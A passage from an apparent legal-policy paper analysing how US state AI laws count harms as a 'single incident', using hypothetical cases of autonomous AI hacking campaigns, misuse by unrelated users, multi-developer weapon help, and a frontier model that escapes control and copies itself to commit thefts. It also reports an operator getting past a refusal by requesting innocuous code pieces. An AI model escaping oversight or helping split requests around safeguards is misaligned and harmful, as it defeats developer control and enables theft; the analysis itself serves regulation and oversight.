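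Many of the known losses involve copied data, which may not count as property damage. SB 53 covers "intangible property", but an owner whose files have been copied still has the files. A state would have to show that the theft reduced the files' value or caused some other loss of property. Ransom payments and stolen money fit the definition more easily.

A campaign would be easier to count as one incident if its victims all depended on the same target. Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who broke into one software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. If the losses in Case B had spread this way, the state could count them all as arising from the breach of the provider, as in the earlier example of the stolen bank records.

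An attack on the coding platform OpenCode in October 2026 was similar in structure but smaller. Forlini reports that it affected 1.4 percent of the platform's users and cost some of them as much as $1,700 each. Even if every victim lost $1,700, it would take more than 588,000 victims for the total to pass $1 billion.

Few reported attacks would clearly satisfy the oversight condition. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a human in the other 197. The tracker covers published cases, not a sample of all attacks, and its categories are not legal ones. Even so, the condition clearly excludes much of the reported AI-enabled crime.

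### One launch or many break-ins?

A state arguing for one incident should rely on the launch of the agents more than on the group's plan. California's legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", and Kerr, the arbitrator in the *Dawson's Field* case, held that a plan alone is not an event, though he accepted that carrying out one decision could be an event. When a person sends agents against a thousand targets with one short instruction, the software carries out all the attacks without another human decision.

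Under this argument, the state can use the fact that nobody intervened after the launch to prove both that the attacks were a single incident and that the oversight condition is met. Some specialist usage also supports treating a campaign as one incident. Anthropic called its 30-target espionage case "a cyberattack", and *AI Hacking Incidents* gives each operation one entry, even if it had many victims. This reading also suits a reporting law, since a report made while the attacks continue could help protect the next targets.

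The developer's best reply is that the harm comes from separate break-ins that can each succeed or fail, even though the launch explains why the attacks happened. The agents that attacked online stores got into only about 8 percent of the sites they tried, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of searching for a weakness at that site. The *Aioi* arbitrators used the same reasoning when they counted what the law firm CMS calls "two successful hijackings", although both were part of one plot. Specialists do not always count by campaign either. The full title of Tenable's article refers to seven incidents and three actors.

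A developer also needs to know when to report. In Case B, the total would pass $1 billion only in the fifth month, and by then the developer would have to know that the same group was behind at least 1,667 attacks. This can be hard to judge. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used different tools and ways of working, and Anthropic linked them into one operation by analyzing their approaches and aims. The British Cyber Monitoring Centre used similar evidence to combine the attacks on two retailers. Such judgments may be sound, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a company has missed a reporting deadline.

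The launch argument is strongest in Case A, if the agents start together and run unattended, because the attacks are also close in time. It is much weaker in Case B, because calling six months of break-ins at 2,000 firms a "single incident" strains the ordinary meaning of the term. In Case C, no launch connects the five releases, because the group decides separately to carry out each one. The state would instead have to persuade a court that the incident is the model's help with the "creation" of the weapon, and that all 75 casualties arose from that help.

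## Repeated misuse of one model by unrelated people

In Case D, 300 people who do not know each other each use the same frontier model to steal $4 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. Unlike the attacks in Cases A to C, these thefts have no common plan linking them. Each person gives the model a short instruction and leaves it to carry out the theft unsupervised, so every theft is conduct that the statute lists. Each theft is far below the $1 billion threshold, but if the thefts count together, the 251st takes the total past it.

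Tests based on a shared plan do not help the state, because these thieves have none. California's *EOTT* decision and its theft statute both add losses together on that basis. Under Illinois's rule on intervening human acts, the thefts are 300 incidents because a different person starts each one. To treat them as one incident, the state has to find a link on the developer's side, and the possible links depend on what the thieves have in common.

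| Version of Case D | What the 300 people share | Possible single incident |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | The same model, used through the developer's service; each person finds a different way past its safeguards | The release of the model |
| Shared flaw | The same model and one safeguard flaw, which the developer already knows about | The release or the flaw |
| Shared copy | One altered copy; the developer released the model openly, and someone removed its safeguards and posted the result | The release or the posting of the copy |

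### The argument for one incident

The argument for treating the release as the incident has three premises:

1. The developer made one decision to release the model.
2. One defect made all the thefts possible.
3. One party, the developer, could have prevented them all.

It resembles the arguments that making asbestos was one occurrence and that a diocese's failure to supervise was one occurrence. Courts split on both.

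Case D assumes a single model, which makes premise 1 true, but real thefts spread over a year might involve several. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on June 1, lists a long series of models behind ChatGPT, including GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. If the thefts involved several models, a state would have to explain why releasing them was one decision.

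Premise 2 fails in the shared-model version. The thieves got past the safeguards in different ways, so they share only the model's general ability to act on a computer, which honest customers also pay for. Real misuse often looks like this. The extortionist and the Chinese and Russian espionage groups in Anthropic's reports all misused its models, but Anthropic described them as separate operations.

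Premise 3 is partly true when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can then suspend a user's account. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But stopping all 300 thieves this way would mean finding 300 accounts. The banks that lost the money might also have been able to stop some of the thefts. A large developer could argue this under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which still allows it to assert that another person or factor is responsible for the harm.

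Even if all three premises were true, they would mainly show that the developer was at fault, which doesn't make the harms a single incident, because one careless company can be responsible for 300 separate incidents.

### Why the text points to the model's conduct

The phrase "involving a frontier model doing" counts against treating the release as the incident, because releasing a model is the developer's act, not the model's. Other parts of SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, also distinguish a release from an incident. A developer's transparency report must give the model's "release date", while the state's form for critical safety incidents must include the date of the incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. An incident during internal use can happen before any release, so "incident" cannot always mean the release. A state could argue that it means the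 release only for public models, but the word would then have two meanings in the same law.

The state's better argument is based on the law's purpose. The Legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Three hundred thefts involving one model are a large-scale risk, even if each is small by the law's standards. A court could use this finding to choose between two plausible readings of "incident", but it would still have to give the word "single" some effect, and counting all the harms from one model release as one incident gives it almost no effect.

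### When everyone exploits the same flaw

A shared flaw is the defect that premise 2 requires. One repair would have blocked all 300 thefts, which gives a court a better reason to join them than the thieves' use of the same product. The closest insurance precedent is the Port of Sunderland case, in which the port's poor security was the one original cause of losses inflicted by unconnected people.

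That contract used much broader wording than "single incident". An English court refused to call the underwriter Outhwaite's ignorance of asbestos risks an event, and a flaw in a model is a similar lasting condition. A state could try to tie the incident to a date, such as the day someone made the flaw public or the day the developer decided not to repair it, but neither of those is a model doing something on the list.

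This is why the shared flaw differs from the earlier example of stolen bank records. In that example, the later thefts all arose from one intrusion by the model, and the intrusion was itself listed conduct. In Case D, the first listed conduct is the first theft, and the other 299 thefts do not arise from it.

The developer's knowledge of the flaw also makes further thefts easier to foresee, which matters because the definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. If a large developer has promised in its published framework to repair known flaws, leaving this one open could violate the framework, and the state could seek a penalty for that violation without adding the thefts together.

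Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight states have filed complaints against OpenAI alleging that some of its safeguards are easy to get around and that internal warnings should have alerted it to dangers in its products. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true, and the claims do not show that many users exploited one particular flaw.

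### When everyone uses one altered copy

The state's facts are strongest in the shared-copy version, because all 300 thefts depend on one act on a specific date, when someone posted a copy of the model without its safeguards. The original developer also remains connected to the harm, because SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". An open release therefore counts as deployment even if a stranger later alters the model. The altered copy is still a frontier model, since that status depends on the computing power used in training, which removing safeguards does not reduce.

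The obstacle is again that a person, not a model, posted the copy. The entry on evading control does not apply, because the developer gave up control by choice. If the model had instead escaped and posted a copy of itself, the escape would be listed conduct, and the state could argue that all the thefts arose from it.

Open release also changes premise 3. Once copies are public, the developer has no accounts to suspend, and its last good chance to prevent the thefts was before release. Counting the thefts together would therefore be most useful in the risk assessment that a large developer must summarize when it releases a model. It would be less useful for incident reporting, because the developer might learn of the thefts only from the news.

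The person who removed the safeguards would probably have no duty to report either. SB 53's reporting duty applies to frontier developers, and someone who alters a finished model using little computing power of their own does not appear to be one. One kind of critical safety incident covers unauthorized changes to a model's weights, but it would not apply here because it requires a death or bodily injury, and the thefts injured nobody.

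### Would every popular model be catastrophic?

If a model's release can count as the incident, a widely used model could cross the threshold simply because so many people use it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. With that many users, 51 serious injuries would be one for every 23.5 million users, and the $1 billion property threshold would be about 83 cents per user. The user total covers all of OpenAI's products, so any single model probably has fewer users, but harms from a release could also accumulate for years.

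A model with N users reaches the casualty threshold when 51 of them suffer serious injuries, or one user in N/51. For a model with a million users, that is one in about 19,600. The model with 1.2 billion users would reach the threshold at an injury rate 1,200 times lower. A safer model could therefore count as a catastrophic risk while a more dangerous one did not, only because more people used the safer one.

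A supporter of adding harms together can reply that the definition still requires listed conduct and a material contribution from the developer. The list leaves out several harms that Bernard and Hendrix found in the states' complaints, including dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, encouragement of delusions and loss of critical thinking. Of the harms they describe, computer crimes by "rogue" agents are the most likely to fit the definition.

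This reply answers the claim that *every* popular model would be catastrophic, but it works better for injuries than for thefts, because theft and extortion are both on the list and are common crimes. The 300 thieves in Case D would be one in four million of OpenAI's weekly users. As models become better at working unsupervised, losses caused by a very small share of customers acting dishonestly could reach $1 billion.

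Some people would accept that result, since $1.2 billion in thefts by one model is a serious harm however many people were behind it. But the label would then give little information about the model. A company with enough customers could foresee total losses above the threshold for almost any model able to steal, so its assessments would nearly always come out the same.

Treating the flaw as the incident would avoid much of this problem. Only thefts that exploited the flaw would count, and they would stop once the developer repaired it. A popular model could still reach the threshold sooner than an obscure one with the same flaw, but popularity alone would not be enough to reach it.

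### Deaths linked to chatbots

The lawsuits against OpenAI are an example of harm to people connected only by the product they used. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve cases about ChatGPT before one judge. The plaintiffs' petition had covered the first eight, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. All eight concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

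Florida's later complaint blames OpenAI's "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world" for helping mass shooters and encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026. That week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the private plaintiffs, announced three further lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied to the states that "no system can be perfect" and that its age-specific protections lead the industry.

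Florida's wording is close to premise 1 because it attributes shootings and suicides by unrelated people to one introduction of a product. But under the AI laws, a court would first have to decide whether the deaths involved conduct on the list, and most of them probably did not.

Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, among other claims. The list includes murder and assault, but not assisted suicide or involuntary manslaughter. The suits also do not describe a model that evaded control. The petition blames "deliberate design choices", such as features meant to make users emotionally dependent, which suggests that the model was working much as its developer intended.

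The shootings do not fit easily either. If a chatbot helps a person plan a murder, the person still carries it out. The list's entry on weapons does not cover guns. So even if 51 people died in ways like those alleged, and a court counted all the deaths as one incident, they would probably not be a catastrophe under these laws.

If the list did include encouraging suicide, the deaths would raise the same counting problem as the shared-model thefts. According to the petition, the cases involve the same defendants, product and version, which is nearly the whole argument for treating the release as the incident. But each death followed different conversations at a different time and place, so a court that counted each instance of the model's harmful conduct would find a separate incident for each death.

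Putting the cases before one judge does not change that count. California courts coordinate lawsuits that share an important question of fact or law, even if the harms come from different events. The petition cites an appeals ruling in favor of coordinating about 600 breast implant cases, although they involved several manufacturers and different designs. Coordination also doesn't require a single trial. OpenAI supported coordinating the twelve cases, while the plaintiffs in two of them opposed it.

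Lawmakers can also regulate chatbots without a catastrophe threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February, would require large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan. It would also have the attorney general set up a system for reporting chatbot safety incidents.

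## Incidents involving several models or developers

Cases A to D each involve a single frontier model, but attackers often use several. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that more and more of the groups OpenAI banned appeared to be using more than one AI model. For example, some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it what else they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A user can also involve several companies' models without meaning to. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one AI agent splits a request into parts and passes them to specialized agents, often built by other companies.

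When several developers' models are involved, the number of incidents is a separate question from which models materially contributed to the harm. A court could find that 60 deaths resulted from a single incident and still conclude that no developer's model materially contributed to more than 50 of them.

### Case E: one attack, two developers

In Case E, a group releases a chemical weapon in a train station and kills 60 people. Developer X's model gave expert-level help with making the weapon, and Developer Y's model gave expert-level help with releasing it. This is plainly one incident. Each developer might argue that the deaths should be divided between the two companies, making each responsible for 30.

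The text of California's SB 53 does not support dividing the deaths between the developers. The risk must be that one developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a model can contribute to a death without being its only cause. If a group needed help from both developers' models to cause 60 deaths, each model contributed to all 60, and both developers meet the threshold.

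California treats shared responsibility for negligence in much the same way. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, provides that defendants cannot avoid responsibility just because someone else was also a substantial factor in the harm. It cites a 1958 ruling that people whose separate acts produce one indivisible result are each liable for the whole. These rules determine who pays compensation, so they are only a guide to interpreting a reporting law.

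None of the three AI laws defines "materially contribute". The closest California test is probably the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), which requires a substantial factor to be more than "remote or trivial". Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it.

That condition could be hard to meet if both models had given the group the same recipe. Each developer could argue that the attack would have gone ahead with the other model's answer. California courts drop the condition when each of two independent causes would have been enough alone, and the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about infections in *Arch*. SB 53 also weakens this defense. Its exclusion for publicly available information requires "a source other than a foundation model", so Developer X cannot use that exclusion by pointing to Developer Y's model.

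If the group ignored one of the recipes, the model that wrote it probably contributed nothing, but the state may be unable to prove which recipe the group followed. People with asbestos-related cancer have faced a similar problem. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that they need not prove whose fibers started the disease, only that a company's products were probably a substantial factor in their risk of getting it. A court might not extend that rule to AI, because an unused recipe, unlike inhaled fibers, does not add to anyone's risk.

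The table varies the facts of Case E.

| What happened | Incidents | Deaths each model contributed to | Who meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60, and the group needed both models | 1 | 60 | Both developers |
| One attack on two buildings; X's model helped only with the first (35 deaths), Y's only with the second (25 deaths) | 1 | 35 and 25 | Neither |
| Two unconnected attacks kill 30 each, one with each model | 2 | 30 | Neither |
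| Two unconnected attacks kill 30 each, and both groups needed both models | 2 | 60 in total, but only 30 per incident | Neither |

The possibility of combined use also affects risk assessments. A developer might find that its model can help with only half the steps needed to make a weapon and conclude that the risk is low. That conclusion is unreliable if another company's model can help with the rest. Developers can hardly call such combinations unforeseeable, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

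### Does each model have to do something on the list?

Suppose Developer Y's model helps a criminal write malware, and Developer X's model then uses the malware in an unsupervised cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The statutory list includes the attack but not helping a person write malware.

The definition uses the phrase "a frontier model" twice, first for the model whose development or use contributes to the harm and then for the model that engages in the listed conduct. It does not specify that these must be the same model. On a literal reading, X's model engages in the listed conduct, and Y's developer also meets the threshold if the malware materially contributed to the damage.

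Developer Y would reply that the list is meant to set out which abilities each company should assess in its own model. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but the wording counts against it, because elsewhere in the same definition the drafters wrote "the frontier model" when they meant one they had already mentioned. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would largely avoid the problem for malware by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the list, if that help is not publicly available.

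### Harm in combination with other software

All three state laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. It may be meant to reassure developers, because the laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for combination with other software.

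For example, a chemical plant might use a program in which a frontier model writes daily summaries and separate software controls the valves. If the control software fails and 60 people die, the model's developer is not responsible for a catastrophe under these laws just because the model was part of the program. The exclusion does not apply if the model wrote the command that opened the wrong valve, even if the control software should have blocked that command.

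The same rule covers Case E because another company's AI model is also software. Neither developer can rely on the exclusion merely because the group also used the other's model. The New York State Senate's provision preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is to blame, but it does not guarantee that the argument will succeed.

A model's contribution is harder to judge when it supplies only small pieces of code. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking operator who asked ChatGPT directly for malicious code. When ChatGPT refused, the operator asked for ordinary-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the operator abilities unavailable from public sources. This finding helps a developer argue that the same harm would have happened anyway, but does not prove it, because help that is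 not new can still make an attack faster or larger.

### Case F: one escape, 5,000 thefts

In Case F, a frontier model evades its developer's control and copies itself to other computers. The copies commit 5,000 thefts of $250,000 each, for a total of $1.25 billion. Only one developer is involved, so the main difficulty is deciding how many incidents occurred. If each theft is a separate incident, none comes near the $1 billion threshold. If all the thefts are one incident, the 4,001st takes the total past it.

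The state has a better argument here than in the case where 300 unconnected thieves used one developer's model, because the escape is itself on the statutory list. The state could argue that the escape is one continuing incident, lasting until someone regains control, and that every theft happened during it.

That argument's weakness is that being at large is a condition, not an event, and could last for years, like the underwriter Outhwaite's ignorance of asbestos risks. The state would do better to argue that the incident was the escape, which has a date, and that all the thefts arose from it. This is enough if a court reads "arising from" as loosely as California courts do in insurance policies. On a stricter reading, the developer could answer that each loss arose from a particular theft.

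Further copying should not create new incidents, because the list covers only evading the control of the model's "frontier developer or user", not evading another company's security when a copy breaks into its server. But if the model escaped three times through three unrelated weaknesses, and each escape led to a third of the thefts, there would be three incidents of about $417 million each, and none would meet the threshold.

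Whether the thefts count as one incident or several matters more for reporting in Case F than it would in a case with casualties. The thefts physically injured nobody, so the escape is not a reportable loss of control under the state laws, though it might still be reportable if the model deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement, so the developer would have to report the escape however the thefts were counted.

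### Copies, modified versions and successors

An exact copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model, like the altered copy in Case D. SB 53's reporting duty covers an incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so the drafters expected that one incident could involve several models from the same developer. It therefore makes little difference whether a court sees the copies in Case F as one model or thousands.

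A court might care more about whether the copies were acting together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting each entity that pursues a coherent set of goals as one AI agent. On that approach, a group of copies could be one agent or many. They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which, since two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. A judge who looked for a common purpose, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Wooden*, would have the same difficulty. The judge could avoid it by treating the escape as the incident.

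Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model, does not take the model below SB 53's computing threshold, because the law adds the developer's fine-tuning to the original training. The vetoed SB 1047 named "covered model derivatives" alongside the models themselves. According to Inside Global Tech, it also used a test for fine-tuned versions based on 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Because SB 53 has no separate term for derivatives, the original developer of a model that someone else has heavily altered might dispute whether its own work still contributed materially to the harm.

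A successor trained from scratch is a new model and has to pass the computing threshold itself. If a developer's old and new models both contributed to one incident, a court could probably add their contributions together, since the same company developed both. But suppose the escaped model in Case F uses fewer than 10^26 operations to train a smaller model, which then commits the thefts. The smaller model is not a frontier model, so its thefts count only if they arose from the first model's escape.

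The laws do not say exactly when a modified model becomes a new one. *How to Count AIs* compares this question to the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after someone has replaced every plank. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" in terms of significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. This definition helps determine when a developer must publish a new report, but not whether two versions are the same model.

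### What each developer can see

In Case E, everyone knows that 60 people died, but both developers may be unaware that their models helped. Developer X's logs contain questions about chemistry, and Developer Y's contain questions about a train station. In Case F, the developer may know that its model escaped but be unable to see what the copies are doing on other people's computers. Because each victim sees only one theft, the total could pass $1 billion without anyone noticing.

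OpenAI's reports show how little a company can learn from its own records. OpenAI could not verify what the Russian-speaking operator did outside its platform, or whether the accounts that asked about DeepSeek later used it. In another case, OpenAI connected an influence operation it had disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025, and credited Anthropic's published report for the discovery. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described the connection as a sign that the group had used both companies' tools.

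Records may also be missing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can currently create copies and subordinate agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which they act. In Case F, investigators might find 5,000 thefts by similar software but be unable to show that all the software came from one escape.

### What reporting rules do about divided evidence

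A developer's deadline to report depends on what it knows. The state agencies can pass reports on, but mainly to other parts of government.

| Law or bill | What starts the deadline | Who else may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies |
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Other government bodies |
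| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | General Assembly, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies |
| FRONTIER Act | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | State attorneys general who opt in |

None of these provisions names other developers as recipients, and the reporting rules do not require a developer to ask its competitors what they have seen. In Case E, an agency could combine two partial reports, but a developer that doesn't know its model was involved has no reason to file one. The anonymized annual summaries will not fill this gap either, and the Illinois General Assembly's text does not require the first one until January 2029.

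Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence. A bank that links hundreds of thefts could report them through the public form, although the state agencies may choose not to review the report. In Case E, police who seize the attackers' computers might find the attackers' conversations with both models. A developer that learns more after filing its first report may amend that report, but the laws do not require it to do so.

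Large developers could also agree to share evidence among themselves. If a company promised in its published framework to exchange information with others, that promise would be enforceable. Some sharing already happens voluntarily. OpenAI passed technical signs of the Russian-speaking operator's activity to industry partners, and Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. But that report covers only the most notable and novel cases, so another developer could not rely on it to find every attack that involved both companies' models.

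The FRONTIER Act would send every developer's reports to one federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could connect reports about the same attack more easily than separate state agencies could. The official would still depend on each developer to recognize that it had something to report.

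## Ways to draft an aggregation rule

Lawmakers who want to define or replace "single incident" first have to decide how much related harm a catastrophe law should add together. They could then borrow wording from laws on oil spills, hacking, company disclosure and terrorism insurance.

Few people have commented on the phrase "single incident" itself. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) says that it "contains no aggregation provision" and proposes grouping incidents by root cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures, and harm spread over many uses of one model, among the field's unsolved problems. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the whole standard too high and ambiguous, and warns that companies read such qualifications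 narrowly. Luskin prefers a proposed federal whistleblower law with no casualty or damage threshold.

### The case for a narrow rule

A chemical attack that kills 80 people in one night can overwhelm a city's hospitals. Forty attacks spread over a year, with two deaths each, kill as many people but put less strain on emergency services at any one time, and ordinary criminal law already covers them. A law on catastrophes can reasonably focus on the first kind.

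Some risk planners also count this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on which harm from a single incident is severe if it includes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of economic damage.

A narrow rule also limits the burden on developers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room for experimentation by relying on disclosure and incident reporting instead of rigid technical requirements. That argument is more about the type of duty than about how harms are counted, but a wide counting rule would also add to the disclosure duties.

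Certainty is in general a good reason to draft a narrow rule, but the current wording, "single incident", is narrow without being clear. Lawyers could argue for years about whether it covers attacks on 40 hospitals in one night. "One attack on one target within 24 hours" would be narrow and fairly clear.

### The case for a wide rule

Eighty deaths are equally bad for the victims and their families whether one attack or several caused them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible event by the harm it would do, then adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 80 people has an expected toll of eight deaths, and so do four attacks that are certain to happen and kill two people each. Under a single-incident limit, only the first risk counts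 as catastrophic.

Supporters of wide rules also say that they remove a reason to split attacks. This argument works for theft laws, because a thief could otherwise avoid a heavier charge by splitting a large theft into small ones. But the AI laws put their duties on developers, and a criminal has little reason to care whether a developer must file a report. The developer might gain, however, by describing a campaign as many separate incidents.

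*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A "decisive" catastrophe is a single abrupt event. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock brings it down, much as individually minor emissions add up to climate change. In her example, set in 2040, AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment combine to weaken society, and a cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off a global breakdown.

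She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. She replies that a simpler model would miss the danger because the complexity is real, and that monitoring could look for early warning signs. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

Her argument supports wider monitoring more than any particular counting rule. The disruptions in her example are dangerous because they make one another worse, but a catastrophe threshold only adds up casualties or damage. Lost trust and surveillance don't count as either, so even the widest aggregation rule would leave them out. The attack on the power grids might well be a catastrophe under the present wording, but a report at that point would come too late.

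Gomez and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested their framework on ten incidents. In one, thousands of uncoordinated users used the AI model Grok to make sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The framework flagged the images for an international response only after grouping them. But they also found that the harm did not reach the "severe" level in any one category of their numerical scale, which had no good measure of distress or lost dignity. A rule for adding incidents together is therefore useful only if the law also measures the relevant harm.

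### Seven wordings and six cases

The table applies seven types of wording to Cases A to F. "Yes" means the harms count together and their total crosses the catastrophe threshold, assuming the models' conduct is on the statutory list.

| Wording | A: 40 hospitals, one night | B: 2,000 firms, six months | C: one weapon, five cities | D: 300 unconnected thieves | E: one attack, two developers | F: one escape, 5,000 thefts |
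|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident (current state laws) | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
| Related incidents, or a series of related occurrences (SB 1047 in June 2024; US securities rule) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if they share a flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Scheme or course of conduct (SB 53 in July 2025; US computer-crime law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
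| Series of occurrences having the same origin (oil and nuclear conventions) | Probably | Probably | Yes | Depends how far back the origin can be | Yes | Yes |
| Same apparent root cause within six months (EU rules) | Depends on the root cause | Depends on the root cause | Yes | Perhaps, if they share a flaw | Yes | Yes, if enough thefts fall within six months |
| An official's decision (US terrorism insurance) | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides |
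| No incident limit (New York's original act; Great American AI Act draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Case D best shows how the wordings differ. Case E shows little difference, because a single attack on a train station needs no aggregation. A legislature that wants to add together the harms from a campaign, but not from every crime committed with a popular model, needs a rule that allows aggregation in Cases A to C and excludes at least the version of Case D in which the thieves share nothing but the model.

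### Joining attacks by plan or relationship

"Scheme or course of conduct" comes closest to that result. Its main fault is that it can add together harms spread over too long a period. If one gang steals $100 million a year under the same plan, the total passes $1 billion in the eleventh year, but few people would call those thefts a catastrophe in the sense of a sudden disaster.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, sets a time limit for adding losses together. Recklessly damaging a computer after breaking into it can bring up to five years in prison if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. In cases brought by the federal government, the total can include losses on other computers from "a related course of conduct", but private plaintiffs cannot use that rule.

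Congress added the rule in 2001. Computer Crime Research Center's *Field Guidance on New Authorities That Relate to Computer Crime* (2003), a copy of guidance on the USA Patriot Act, explains that the earlier law had left it unclear whether prosecutors could add up losses on different computers. Its example is a hacker who breaks into five computers on ten dates. An AI law could copy the split between public and private cases by adding harms together broadly for reports to the government and leaving the rules for victims' lawsuits unchanged.

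A rule that adds together harms from the same plan requires evidence about the attackers. Prosecutors can gather it with search warrants, but a developer may see only a set of accounts that could belong to one group or many. Before any attack, the developer can still apply the rule quite well by estimating how much damage one determined group could do with the model in a year.

"Related" is a looser word than "scheme". The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those important to investors. The definition of an incident in CustomsMobile's *§ 229.106* includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Cybersecurity Disclosure* explains that a company may therefore have to disclose related intrusions even if each would be immaterial on its own.

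According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, the SEC first proposed a wider rule that would have required companies to report individually immaterial incidents once they became material in total. The final rule dropped that requirement and added the word "related" to the definition, so that companies add up only connected incidents. AI lawmakers could make the same compromise.

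The definition does not specify what makes occurrences related. A shared attacker is an obvious link, but a shared software flaw or even a shared method might be enough. A public company can at least investigate, because the intrusions affect its own information systems. An AI developer would have to judge whether intrusions at other companies were related, and before release it could only guess which future attacks a regulator might consider related.

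### Joining harms by origin or root cause

The 1992 oil pollution liability convention and the Paris nuclear liability convention both define an incident to include a series of occurrences "having the same origin". If a tanker leaks on Monday and again on Thursday because of the same collision, the two leaks are one incident. The wording suits physical accidents, where investigators can usually trace a leak to a particular ship or reactor.

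For software, many things could count as the origin. The origin of the 300 thefts in Case D might be the 300 separate decisions to steal, a single safeguard flaw, or the model's training. A court that chose the training would add together every crime committed with a popular model. The evidence needed would depend on the court's choice, so a developer could not confidently apply the rule in advance.

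The treaties also group losses for a different reason. They limit what a shipowner or nuclear operator must pay for each incident, so counting several leaks as one can protect the company responsible. The same words in a reporting law would increase the company's duties, so their use in treaties doesn't suggest that industry would accept them in an AI law.

EU rules under DORA, which covers digital security in finance, and NIS2, a wider cybersecurity law, use a more practical test. They combine recurring incidents that have the same apparent root cause and occur within six months. Because the cause only has to be apparent, a company can apply the test without finishing a full investigation.

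This test would cover the version of Case D in which all the thieves exploit one flaw, but it could miss a campaign whose members got past the safeguards in different ways. Its results depend on how lawmakers define a root cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest three categories: technical, capability and contextual. If a shared capability is enough, the model's ability to steal may be the root cause of every theft in Case D.

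Under the EU rules, a company mostly groups failures in its own services, which it can examine. An AI developer could group attacks by the safeguard that failed, if its records show which one did. It could also apply the test before release by estimating how much harm a single flaw might allow in six months, although it cannot list undiscovered flaws.

### Leaving it to an official, or dropping the limit

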